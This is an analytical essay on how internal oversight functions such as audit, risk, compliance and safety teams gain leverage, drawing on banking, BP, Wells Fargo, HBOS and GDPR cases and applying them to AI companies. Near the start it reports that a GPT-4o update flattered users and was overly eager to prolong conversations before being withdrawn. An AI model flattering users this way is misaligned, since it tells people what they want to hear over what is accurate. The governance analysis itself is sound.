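# Design features that give internal oversight functions real leverage

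## What internal oversight functions do and what gives them leverage

An internal oversight function is a unit or officer inside an organisation whose job is to check other people's decisions against rules or risk limits. Internal auditors, compliance officers, risk officers and safety engineers all do this work, in banks, airlines, drug companies, shipyards and, more recently, AI companies. The organisation they check pays their salaries. Some of them change what it does, while others write accurate memos about decisions that go ahead regardless. An outsider would struggle to tell which is which from the organisation chart.

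In April 2025, for example, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations, and put those through A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions and the company compares their responses. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Then the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, tried that version by hand and said it felt off. It gushed over users and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday,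 April 25. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose to follow good test results over "the subjective flags of the expert testers," a decision it now calls wrong. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's account, the reviewers had a vague unease that they could not make more specific because no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, whereas the employees' account implies that the reviewers identified the hazard and were overruled.

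For the team's view to stop the launch, someone with authority over the release would have had to hear the objection undiluted. The objection would have had to count without numbers to support it, or the team would have needed the staff and time to produce them. Team members would have had to feel safe pressing the point, and OpenAI would have needed a rule for what happens when testers and usage figures disagree. Under its existing rules, only safety evaluations could block a launch, and those dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, which would provide the numbers, and adopted a rule that behaviour problems are grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative signals alone. It did not name anyone with the right to invoke that rule when the usage figures look good.

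In 2019, Instagram staff and executives disagreed over whether to lift a temporary ban on photo filters that mimic the effects of cosmetic surgery. The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026) describes emails shown in court, according to which teams working on policy, communications and well-being wanted to keep the ban while they gathered data on possible harm to teenage girls. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of its parent company, preferred to lift it and keep the filters out of the app's recommendations. Zuckerberg testified that he had not found the anecdotal examples convincing as "clear evidence" of harm (Fortune, 2026). The teams that wanted caution therefore had to prove harm while they were still asking for time to collect the evidence. The recommendation limit may have been a concession to them, though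 the emails come from litigation and show only part of the argument.

By late 2026, similar disagreements concerned far more powerful systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen anonymous sources for the claim that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some fear that executives will put profit first. Both companies responded with examples of restraint. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic pointed to delays it had accepted in training a recent model. Anthropic also has a responsible scaling officer who checks such decisions internally, and OpenAI has a safety advisory group that does the same.

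### Leverage

An oversight function's leverage is the degree to which an organisation's decisions differ from those it would have made without the function. Leverage is hard to observe because it depends on this counterfactual. Suppose a safety team reviews 100 launches in a year and objects to ten, and managers change three of those ten. Managers might have changed one of the three anyway, after complaints from customers. Product teams may also have dropped a dozen risky features before the review because they knew what the reviewers would say. A function that never blocks anything can therefore have a great deal of leverage or none, so counting blocked launches is not enough to measure it. Leverage also does not imply good judgement, since a reviewer who stops sound products has leverage too.

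Model Behavior seems to have had no leverage over the April 2025 launch. OpenAI shipped the same version it would have shipped without a manual check. Events then proved the team right, but even that had less effect than one might expect. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount, the company went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

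### The three lines

The usual framework for classifying oversight jobs is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. It sorts people by their relation to a risk. At a bank, for example, the loan officer who grants a loan belongs to the first line, which runs the business and owns the risk that the borrower defaults. The credit-risk team that sets lending limits and queries loans close to them belongs to the second line, which sets and monitors the rules. Internal audit is the third line. Months later, an auditor checks a sample of files to see whether loan officers kept to the limits and whether the credit-risk team's reports to the board were accurate.

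Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, writes that the three lines model emerged around the turn of the century and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2021, the figure was 88% among heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Both figures rely on auditors' descriptions of their organisation's structure and don't measure what that structure achieves.

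Internal oversight functions differ in what they check and what they can do about the problems they find. Compliance officers check whether an action is lawful and within the company's own rules. Their strongest source of leverage is the law, since a manager who overrules them may have to explain the decision to a regulator. Risk managers assess how much risk the company is taking. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, lists their tasks as identifying, measuring and monitoring risks, recommending ways to control them and reporting on exposures, all against a level of risk that the company's board has approved. Safety engineers study a physical or technical system, such as an aircraft or a submarine, and work out how it could fail and what conditions must be met before anyone operates it. Some organisations require their approval before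 operation can begin, while others give them only an advisory role.

Internal auditors examine everyone else's work. The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of audit advises it on how far to trust that report (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Part-time directors need this second opinion because most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they are supposed to supervise.

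Under the IIA's Three Lines Model, oversight functions tend to have either independence or power over decisions, but not both. The board hires and fires the head of audit, meets that person without management in the room, and guarantees access to people and data. In return, auditors stay out of management decisions, so they cannot stop a launch. The IIA kept this arrangement when it revised the model in July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises the auditors' role as excluding any "decision-making authority". Risk and compliance staff are close enough to a decision to change it, and for that reason the IIA's earlier paper described them as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line. A company that wants a reviewer who is both independent and able to block a decision has to make special arrangements.

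Real teams can also belong to more than one line. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT's voice warmer before it had to judge whether the voice had become too warm, so it had a stake in the product it was checking. The IIA allows teams to combine business and oversight roles in this way. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks complains that the 2026 wording, under which the second line provides "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", also fits information security, finance and much of the rest of a company. Marks presents this as a new weakening of the definition, although the previous paper used nearly the same words. Marks ends by asking which decision by a board or senior manager the IIA's model changes, and that question is harder to dismiss.

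### Why a company may create a weak function

Sociologists of organisations use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice. Oversight posts are prone to it because regulators, investors and customers can see that a company has a chief risk officer, but can rarely see what happened the last time that officer objected. The company pays the officer a salary, but obeying the officer might mean giving up a product launch. A company that creates the post but leaves it weak can therefore gain most of the outside approval while avoiding most of the expense. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers who sincerely want a risk officer may still find a good reason to go ahead each time a deadline looms.

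The approval can be easy to earn. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety policies of AI companies, partly on whether the company has designated people who can advise and challenge management. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received half marks because its policy sets up a governance board that "can be assumed" to play that role. The board may well do so, but a board that never challenged anyone would have received the same score. Schuett describes how practice could diverge from such policies. Several AI developers have committed to pause if their safeguards fall short, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have strong incentives to find them adequate. Outside checks would not necessarily catch this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues,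 2025) found that outside evaluators test particular model capabilities and safeguards, but found little sign that anyone verifies whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

### Five design choices

Anyone who sets up an oversight function, or wants to know whether an existing one is decoupled, has five choices to look at.

- The reporting line determines who hears a finding, and a line to the board guards against the executive who softens or buries criticism of a favourite project.
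- Rules on appointment and removal protect a head of function who would otherwise lose the job for an unwelcome finding.
- Money and staff matter because a reviewer without the skill or the hours to contest technical evidence will end up accepting it.
- Decision rights, which run from giving advice to blocking an action, deal with the finding that everybody reads and nobody has to act on.
- Access and escalation rights help the reviewer who sees only what the business chooses to show, or whose own manager refuses to pass a concern upward.

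Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines that include several of these weaknesses: second-line staff may be too close to the profit-making staff, lack the expertise to challenge them, and fail to notice that the first line has selected the information they receive. The choices also depend on one another. A right to block launches is of little use to a reviewer who hears about a launch only when it is publicly announced, and full access to the data does not help a reviewer who expects to be fired for using it.

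### How to read the evidence

There is little direct evidence on the three lines model as a whole. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and suggested this is because researchers cannot feasibly run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves and no two companies implement the model in the same way. The model has failed to prevent past scandals, but this is weak evidence against it because the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Its popularity is weak evidence in its favour, since companies may simply copy one another. The evidence for individual parts and design features is better, and comes in five main forms.

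Correlations across companies are the most common kind of evidence. Researchers measure the strength of the risk function at many firms and check whether those with stronger functions lose less money or break fewer rules. But careful firms tend to choose both a strong function and low risk. Suppose 5% of 100 cautious banks get into trouble, as do 20% of 100 bold ones. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have powerful risk officers who make no difference, 8% of the banks with powerful officers will get into trouble, against 17% of the rest. The bias can also run the other way, when regulators force troubled firms to strengthen their functions and strong functions become more common at risky firms. Correlations can show that a pattern holds among real companies at scale, but they cannot by themselves show that a firm copying the structure would get the same result.

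Comparisons within a single company remove some of this bias. In one study that Schuett cites, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. Differences between companies cannot explain that result. But perceived risk is subjective, and if auditors went first to the riskiest units, as audit plans usually require, those units had more risk to reduce.

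Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of one feature. Researchers give auditors or managers a written case, randomly vary a single detail, such as whether the auditor reports to the finance director or to the board, and compare the judgements. Any systematic difference must come from that detail. However, the company is invented and nobody's career depends on the answer. These experiments can therefore show that a feature shifts judgement and in which direction, but they provide much less evidence of how large the shift would be in an office where the finance director also sets the bonuses.

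Accident inquiries give the most detailed evidence of how an oversight function failed. Investigators with legal powers can establish who knew what, on which day, and at which desk a warning stopped, and no survey comes near that. But inquiries examine only failures, so they cannot show how often functions of a given design fail. When a safety engineer prevents a crash, there is no crash to investigate, and other organisations may run for decades with the same weak arrangement and never appear in a report. The OpenAI episode has the same defect, because it became public only when the launch went wrong. Launches that testers disliked and users then enjoyed produced no post-mortem, so the record cannot show how often the testers' unease is a false alarm.

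Natural experiments come closest to a real trial. In these, an outside event changes oversight arrangements at some firms for reasons unrelated to their riskiness. For example, if a law requires banks above a certain size to appoint a risk officer, researchers can compare banks just above the threshold with those just below it, before and after the change. Such events are rare. These studies also measure the effect of forcing banks to appoint a risk officer, and a bank that does so only because the law requires it may appoint a weak one.

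Agreement between different forms of evidence is more convincing than another study of the same form, because their flaws differ. Even when they agree, findings from banks or airlines may not carry over to AI developers. Schuett points out that AI developers focus unusually heavily on research and that a general-purpose technology creates broader risks than most products do. Schuett also suspects that how a company implements the oversight model matters more than whether it has adopted it at all.

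## Choosing whom the function reports to

Suppose a bank's risk officer concludes that the mortgage division is lending to people who will not be able to repay. If the officer reports to the head of that division, the finding goes first to the person whose results depend on the loans. If the officer reports to the finance chief, it goes to someone who has promised investors a certain profit this quarter. The chief executive can see the whole bank, but probably approved the expansion into mortgages. A committee of the board is further from the lending, but it may meet only four times a year and know little about mortgages.

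The higher up the hierarchy an oversight function reports, the less stake the person receiving its findings has in the result, but the less they know about the work.

| The function reports to | Main advantage | Whose decisions it will struggle to check |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a business unit | Daily contact with the work and early news of plans | The unit head's |
| General counsel or finance chief | A senior sponsor with related expertise | The sponsor's department's, and any decision the sponsor has to defend |
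| Chief executive | Authority over every department | The chief executive's |
| Board committee | A hearing that management does not control | The board's, such as a strategy it has approved |

### Functional and administrative lines

Companies can split supervision of an oversight function between two superiors. Functional reporting means answering to a body for mandate, plan, budget, appointment and appraisal. Administrative reporting means answering to a manager for day-to-day matters such as expenses and office support. A head of internal audit might submit the annual audit plan to the board's audit committee and a travel claim to the chief executive.

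Internal auditors have the most developed rules on this. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025, require the board to set up a direct reporting relationship with the head of audit, approve the audit charter, plan and budget, and authorise the head's appointment and removal. For administrative reporting, the standards recommend the chief executive but accept another senior officer if the company adds suitable safeguards. This recommendation is one of the "considerations for implementation", which the institute describes as common and preferred practices rather than mandatory requirements.

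The administrative line exists because an auditor who dealt only with directors would have little standing with the executives who run the company. It becomes a problem when the auditor has to examine the boss's department. The institute gives the example of a head of audit who reports to the finance chief and audits the treasury, which also reports to the finance chief. In a 2013 survey of 554 internal audit managers in North America, 37% said their head of audit reported administratively to the finance chief and 33% said to the chief executive, according to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*. The US Federal Reserve had recently encouraged banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have their head of audit report administratively to the chief executive.

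In practice, the two lines overlap. The Institute of Internal Auditors asks only that the board give senior management its input on the head of audit's appraisal and pay. It also lists performance reviews among the administrative processes that a charter should describe. So a head of audit can have a direct line to the board and still get an annual review from the chief executive. The organisation chart will show only the line to the board, so anyone judging a function should find out who writes that review. The rules also cover only internal audit, so a company that creates a risk or safety function has to work out its own split between the two lines.

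### How banks fared in the 2007–2008 crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether banks' results were related to whom their chief risk officers reported to. The reporting lines came from documents covering 2006, the last full year before the crisis, so crisis losses could not have caused them. This information was available for 85 fairly large US banks, with median assets of about $10 billion. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief.

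The researchers' two main measures of performance were the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008 and its return on equity, which they calculated as net income over 2007 and 2008 divided by shareholders' equity at the end of 2006. They used regressions to allow for differences in size, capital, lending and other features.

Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had share returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than those of the 72 other banks, depending on the controls used. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were 28 to 37 points lower. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its value. Taking the smaller estimates at face value, an otherwise average bank would have lost about 2% with a line to the board and 54% with a line to the chief executive. Return on equity was also 6.7 to 9.5 points higher with the board line and 11.5 to 16.6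 points lower with the chief executive line, against an average of about 11%.

More visible signs of good risk management were less reliably linked to higher share returns. Having a chief risk officer among the top executives made no detectable difference. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often, and the estimates imply that it had to meet six or seven times a year for the bank to do equally well. These results are roughly what one would expect if some banks had created committees and senior posts mainly for show.

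The reporting-line effect is suspiciously large. The estimate depends on 13 banks, and the main regression fits 16 explanatory variables to 85 observations. One or two disasters among the six banks where the risk officer reported to the chief executive could account for much of their poor average. Those six also did much worse than the 72 other banks, which is odd. If a senior reporting line gives a risk officer leverage, reporting to the chief executive should work better than having a head of risk under the finance chief. Perhaps the chief executives stifled their risk officers, or perhaps the six banks were unusually risky for other reasons.

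Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that the link may not be causal, since a board's caution could explain both the reporting line and the good result. They could address this with an instrument, meaning something that changes a bank's reporting line and affects its performance only through that change, but they say no valid instrument exists. Banks that suffered in the 1998 financial crisis tended to suffer again in 2007–2008, which suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk. To check for this, the researchers added each bank's 1998 performance to the regression, and the reporting-line estimates barely changed. That makes a long-standing difference in caution a less likely explanation, although a bank's board and strategy can change a lot in eight years.

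Even a sound causal estimate would not show how the reporting line worked, because the researchers had data on share prices and profits but not on decisions that risk officers changed. They also warn that the structure may reduce a bank's profit in normal years. That reduction may be acceptable for a function that exists to prevent rare disasters.

### Why a line to the board can soften the message

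Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, found that reporting to the audit committee made internal auditors more guarded, even though companies adopt this reporting line so that auditors can speak freely. Their experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors varied the level of fraud risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee. Auditors felt more personal threat when they had to report high risk to the committee, and they responded by giving lower assessments of the risk.

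The Internal Audit Foundation, which offers the study to auditors, suggests that the audit committee's power may be responsible. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave these committees substantial authority over internal audit. When an auditor tells a manager that fraud risk is high, the manager can explain or fix the problem. Reporting the same rating to the committee may start an inquiry. If the alarm proves false, the auditor has embarrassed executives in front of their supervisors and must keep working with those executives. An auditor worried about this could rate a borderline high risk as moderate.

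The auditor's career prospects seem to matter too. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground, where people spend a few years before they move into management. In another experiment, 88 internal auditors from the gaming industry assessed the risks of a large investment that management and the audit committee disagreed about. The reporting line made no significant difference to their assessments when audit was not a training ground. When it was, auditors who reported to senior management shifted their assessments towards what management wanted. Reporting to the board did help in that setting, because it protected auditors from the people who would decide on their next job.

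Seniority can also protect people from an auditor's criticism. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) describes an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to classify a bad "tone at the top" as a material weakness, the label for a serious flaw in financial controls, than a fault in a specific process. Board members should probably expect audit reports to be gentler about problems that involve more senior people.

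These results are compatible with the bank study. Aebi and colleagues looked at how banks performed, whereas Norman and colleagues looked at what individual auditors were willing to write. A line to the board could weaken some warnings and still increase leverage if directors act on more of the warnings they receive. For example, auditors might find ten serious problems, report all ten to managers and see three fixed. With a line to the board, they might report only six as serious, and the directors might insist on fixing five. But if fear led the auditors to report only two, the company would be better off with the line to management. The experiment shows that a line to the board softens warnings but not by how much, so it can't settle which case is more common.

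A company can try to keep the benefit of having auditors report to the board while reducing the threat. The obvious step is to make sure that auditors cannot lose a job or a promotion over an unwelcome rating, which depends on who controls removal and pay. Regular private meetings would help make contact with directors routine. Directors can also agree in advance what evidence justifies a "high" rating, and accept some false alarms as normal. If auditors record their rating before they discuss it with anyone senior, any later change will at least be visible.

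These suggestions are inferred from the likely mechanism, and plausible remedies do not always work. Norman and colleagues also tested decomposition, in which auditors assess the components of fraud risk separately instead of making only an overall judgement, but it did not bring the expected benefits. A more detailed form will probably not help much if the person filling it in still fears whoever will read it.

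### Wells Fargo

The case for removing risk staff from business heads' control rests partly on scandals like the one at Wells Fargo. Under pressure to sell, thousands of the bank's workers opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, and in 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an investigation of the Community Bank, the division where workers had opened the accounts. The directors' lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

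The Community Bank's risk staff reported to the head of the division, the executive whose sales practices they were supposed to check. A risk officer who thought the sales goals were driving employees to cheat would have had to tell the person responsible for those goals. Accepting the criticism would have meant losing sales, so that executive had an incentive to blame a few dishonest employees instead.

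The bank had evidence of a wider problem. Over five years, it fired 5,300 employees in connection with sales practices. The board said it did not know this until the authorities announced the penalty in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Any single dismissal looks like one employee's misconduct, but somebody with no stake in the sales figures might have asked why so many people in the same division kept committing the same offence. A risk officer who reported to someone outside the division could have raised that question with them.

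The Wells Fargo case is good evidence that having risk officers report to the business head is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that having them report to the board would have prevented the scandal. Bloxham (2017) argues in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the investigation largely ignored the board's central part in the failure. According to the California State Assembly, the four directors who ran the investigation included the board's chair and vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee. They had an obvious interest in blaming people lower in the company. If Bloxham is right, a risk officer who reported directly to these directors would have been reporting to people who were part of the problem.

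### A central safety line at BP

Heavy industry has the same dispute over safety engineers. In *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins argues that a company's culture follows from how it is organised, so campaigns to win employees' hearts and minds seldom work. In a decentralised company, each site or business unit decides how to manage its own risks, and profit and production tend to take priority over safety. Hopkins therefore favours central control of major risks, with specialists who answer to a safety line independent of the business units. His case studies come from the petroleum and mining industries and the Australian Air Force. In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo describe three more situations, at an oil and gas company, in which they think decentralisation contributed to the bad outcome.

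The standard example is BP, where an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, head office had closely monitored whether each business unit met its cost-cutting targets but left process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks) to the sites. Hopkins suggests that a quick way to tell what a company cares about is to look at what it centralises. McDonald's centralises quality control because it wants customers to have the same experience everywhere, whereas BP had centralised financial performance.

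After the explosion, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed BP's American refineries. It found that BP had given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. According to the panel, as quoted in the trade magazine SHP, executives either did not receive information about safety deficiencies at some refineries or "did not effectively respond" to what they received. A central reporting line for safety addresses the first possibility, because local managers can no longer withhold the information, but it does much less to make executives act on what they hear.

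In 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. BP then set up a central safety and operational risk function whose head reported to the chief executive. It placed specialists from the function inside the operating businesses and gave them the power to intervene. BP also replaced its chief executive and changed much else in the same period, so it is impossible to tell from its later safety record how much the new reporting line contributed.

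There are good reasons to keep safety staff close to operations. An engineer who works at a refinery every day knows which valve sticks and which alarm the operators have learned to ignore. Operators are more likely to mention a near miss to a colleague than to a visitor from headquarters. Some decisions on a rig cannot wait for a reply from an office in another time zone. And if headquarters is responsible for safety, a site manager may come to treat it as somebody else's job.

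Most of these arguments are about where safety staff work, while Hopkins's is mainly about whom they answer to. A company can put an engineer in the control room and still have a central safety chief decide that engineer's appraisal and next posting. BP had this kind of arrangement after 2010. It reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because an engineer who works with the production team every day will want to get on with them, whoever does the appraisal. The central chief also has to visit often enough to notice when an engineer has stopped raising objections.

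### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

The most contested option for compliance officers is reporting to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. In November 2023, the inspector general of the US health department advised firmly against this in general guidance for healthcare organisations. The passage quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance* says that compliance officers should report directly to the chief executive or the board, should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, and should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) counts this among the agency's strongest statements on the independence of compliance officers. Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines* (2023) notes that the guidance is nonbinding.

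Kusserow (2023) reports in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* that legal counsel still oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations. A contributor to Compliance Today (2024) reports hearing more and more often about compliance leaders whose organisations had pushed them under the general counsel or another department head. That is one practitioner's impression, and Kusserow's figure doesn't measure how well the arrangement works.

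Companies have reasons for having compliance report to the general counsel. Compliance largely involves interpreting the law, and two departments that do this separately may give managers conflicting advice. The chief executive already listens to the general counsel, but may not listen to a mid-level compliance officer. Lawyers can also bring an investigation under attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. A small organisation may be unable to afford another senior executive.

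The objection to having the compliance officer report to the general counsel is that their jobs conflict when something has gone wrong. A hospital's compliance officer might discover, for example, that the hospital has been overcharging a government health programme. The officer would want to know how far back the errors go, so that the hospital can repay the money and correct its billing. The general counsel has to protect the hospital's legal position, and may prefer a narrower inquiry and fewer written records. Both would be doing their jobs properly. But if the officer works for the general counsel, the general counsel can settle the disagreement alone, and the chief executive may never learn of it.

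That seems to me the decisive point, and the benefits of the arrangement do not depend on it.

A general counsel can direct a particular investigation to secure privilege, and advise the compliance officer on the law, without being the officer's boss. Small organisations have a better excuse for making the officer report to the general counsel, though they could still let the officer take disagreements between them to the chief executive.

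The inspector general's guidance leaves open the choice between the chief executive and the board. Reporting to the chief executive is enough for much compliance work, since a chief executive rarely has a personal stake in how a billing clerk codes a claim. That changes if the errors come from revenue targets that the chief executive set.

### A rule for choosing

A designer can start with the most consequential decision the function will check, and find the most senior person who makes that decision or depends on its outcome. The functional line should go to someone above that person. At Wells Fargo, that meant someone above the head of the Community Bank. For an auditor of the treasury, it means someone above the finance chief. If the chief executive personally decides whether to launch a product, the people who check the launch need a line to the board.

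The administrative line can then go to the chief executive, or to another senior executive who does not run the activity under review. Oversight staff can work alongside the people they check, provided that the head of the oversight function controls their appraisals and postings. The body at the top also has to be able to act in time. A committee that meets quarterly is little help when a launch is days away, so the function needs at least one director who can respond between meetings.

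Sometimes there is nobody suitable above the decision-maker. When Instagram's staff disagreed with Mark Zuckerberg over cosmetic-surgery filters, the board could not have given them an independent hearing, because he chaired it and held most of the company's voting power. Changing whom reviewers report to within such a company cannot solve this problem. They would need a route to someone outside it, such as a regulator.

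## Setting the rules for appointing and removing its head

If the chief executive can dismiss a risk officer at will, the officer gains little from a reporting line to the board, access to data or even the right to block a launch. An officer who uses any of these powers against the chief executive's wishes could be dismissed. The chief executive does not have to make this threat openly, because the officer will understand the risk, as will any staff who remember what happened to the last person who objected.

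Whoever can dismiss the officer can usually choose the successor too. The powers belong to the post, so a company can leave the charter that grants them unchanged and appoint someone who will never use them.

Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he had warned the board that the bank's controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He lost his job in late 2004, and in 2009 he told a parliamentary committee that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for raising those concerns. By Moore's account, the bank then put a sales manager with no experience of risk management in charge of risk. Moore brought a whistleblower claim, and HBOS settled it on confidential terms. In 2008 the bank came close to collapse, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the help of public money.

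HBOS and Crosby rejected Moore's account, and an investigation by KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, did not support it. Moore had mostly worried about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, but its largest losses came from corporate lending, so keeping him might not have saved the bank. The evidence about his successors is stronger. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the bank's later heads of risk had lacked experience in the field and had known that their career prospects lay elsewhere in the bank. Protection from dismissal makes little difference to people in that position, because they are unlikely to do anything that would get them dismissed.

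### Six protections

A company can make its officer harder to remove in several ways, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Protection | What the company must do | How a determined chief executive can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Win a vote of the directors | Brief the directors before the officer can |
| Public disclosure | Announce the removal | Negotiate a resignation "for personal reasons" |
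| Notice with reasons | Wait, and explain the decision in writing | Wait, and write something plausible |
| Fixed term | Keep the officer until the term ends | Decline to renew it |
| Removal only for cause | Prove misconduct, incapacity or another listed ground | Collect evidence of minor faults |
| Legal bar on dismissal for doing the job | Have a reason unrelated to the officer's work | Give a different reason and let the officer try to disprove it |

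Board approval is a stronger check when more directors have to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), where a board or commission heads a US federal agency, two-thirds of its members must consent in writing to the removal of the inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency. At the Postal Service, seven of the nine governors must agree, and they need good cause. A chief executive who had recruited five of nine directors could win a simple majority vote with their support alone, but would need two more votes under the Postal Service's rule.

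A fixed term protects an officer only if the company cannot end it early. Congress gave FBI directors a ten-year term, but this mainly limits how long they can serve. Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

The legal bar comes last because the company cannot repeal it and a court can enforce it. But it covers fewer dismissals than a for-cause rule, since it applies only when the officer was dismissed because of their work. The reason for a dismissal is often disputed, as it was when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. A for-cause rule spares the officer from having to prove a motive. If the rule exists only in the company's by-laws, though, the people who want the officer gone may be able to change it, so the best protection is a for-cause rule that has the force of law.

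### What bank regulators require

Banking rules mostly rely on the weaker protections. The main international standard is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which the committee still lists as current. Under these principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the position. If the officer is removed, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

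The conversation with the supervisor is probably the most useful part. A public announcement can be two polite sentences, but a supervisor can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with what its examiners have seen at the bank. It may also know that the officer had recently objected to something. But the principles do not give the supervisor a veto, and they do not require a fixed term or good cause for removal. They also apply to a particular post, the chief risk officer, so such a rule might not have covered Moore, who ran regulatory risk at HBOS and not the whole risk function.

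In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has guidelines called heightened standards for large institutions. They call for the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of any chief risk executive. The guidelines date from 2014 and formalised a supervisory programme that began in 2010, after the financial crisis (OCC, 2025).

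These guidelines cover banks with average total assets of at least $50 billion, but the OCC has proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, partly to reduce the regulatory burden. According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), this should cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. Whether the guidelines still cover a bank between the two thresholds depends on whether the OCC has made the change final. If it has, the bank's directors can still keep their vote on the risk officer's removal, but they are also free to give it up.

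There is little evidence on how much these rules achieve. Aebi and colleagues linked risk officers' reporting lines to banks' losses in the financial crisis, but did not record who could dismiss the officers. Legal cases are more informative because they show what happens when an employer tests a protection.

### Data protection officers in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors whether they handle personal data lawfully. At a retailer, for example, the officer might find that the marketing department keeps customers' addresses longer than the law allows. Article 38(3) bars the retailer from instructing the officer on how to carry out these tasks, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them. It also requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management.

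In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the ban on penalties broadly, to cover any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a punishment. The ban also protects outside contractors as well as employees. This breadth matters because retaliation often stops short of dismissal, as engineers at Boeing have complained.

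However, Article 38(3) bans dismissal only when the officer's work is the reason, so the retailer could say that it was cutting costs. German law closes this gap for officers whom companies must appoint. A company can dismiss such an officer only for "just cause", meaning facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to keep the person until the end of a notice period. The employer must act within two weeks of learning those facts, so it cannot rely on an offence it has long known about. For a year after stepping down, officers remain protected against losing their employment.

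Leistritz, a German company, made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. That July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both jobs. The German courts ruled that a restructuring did not give the company just cause to dismiss her. On appeal, Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether a member state could protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

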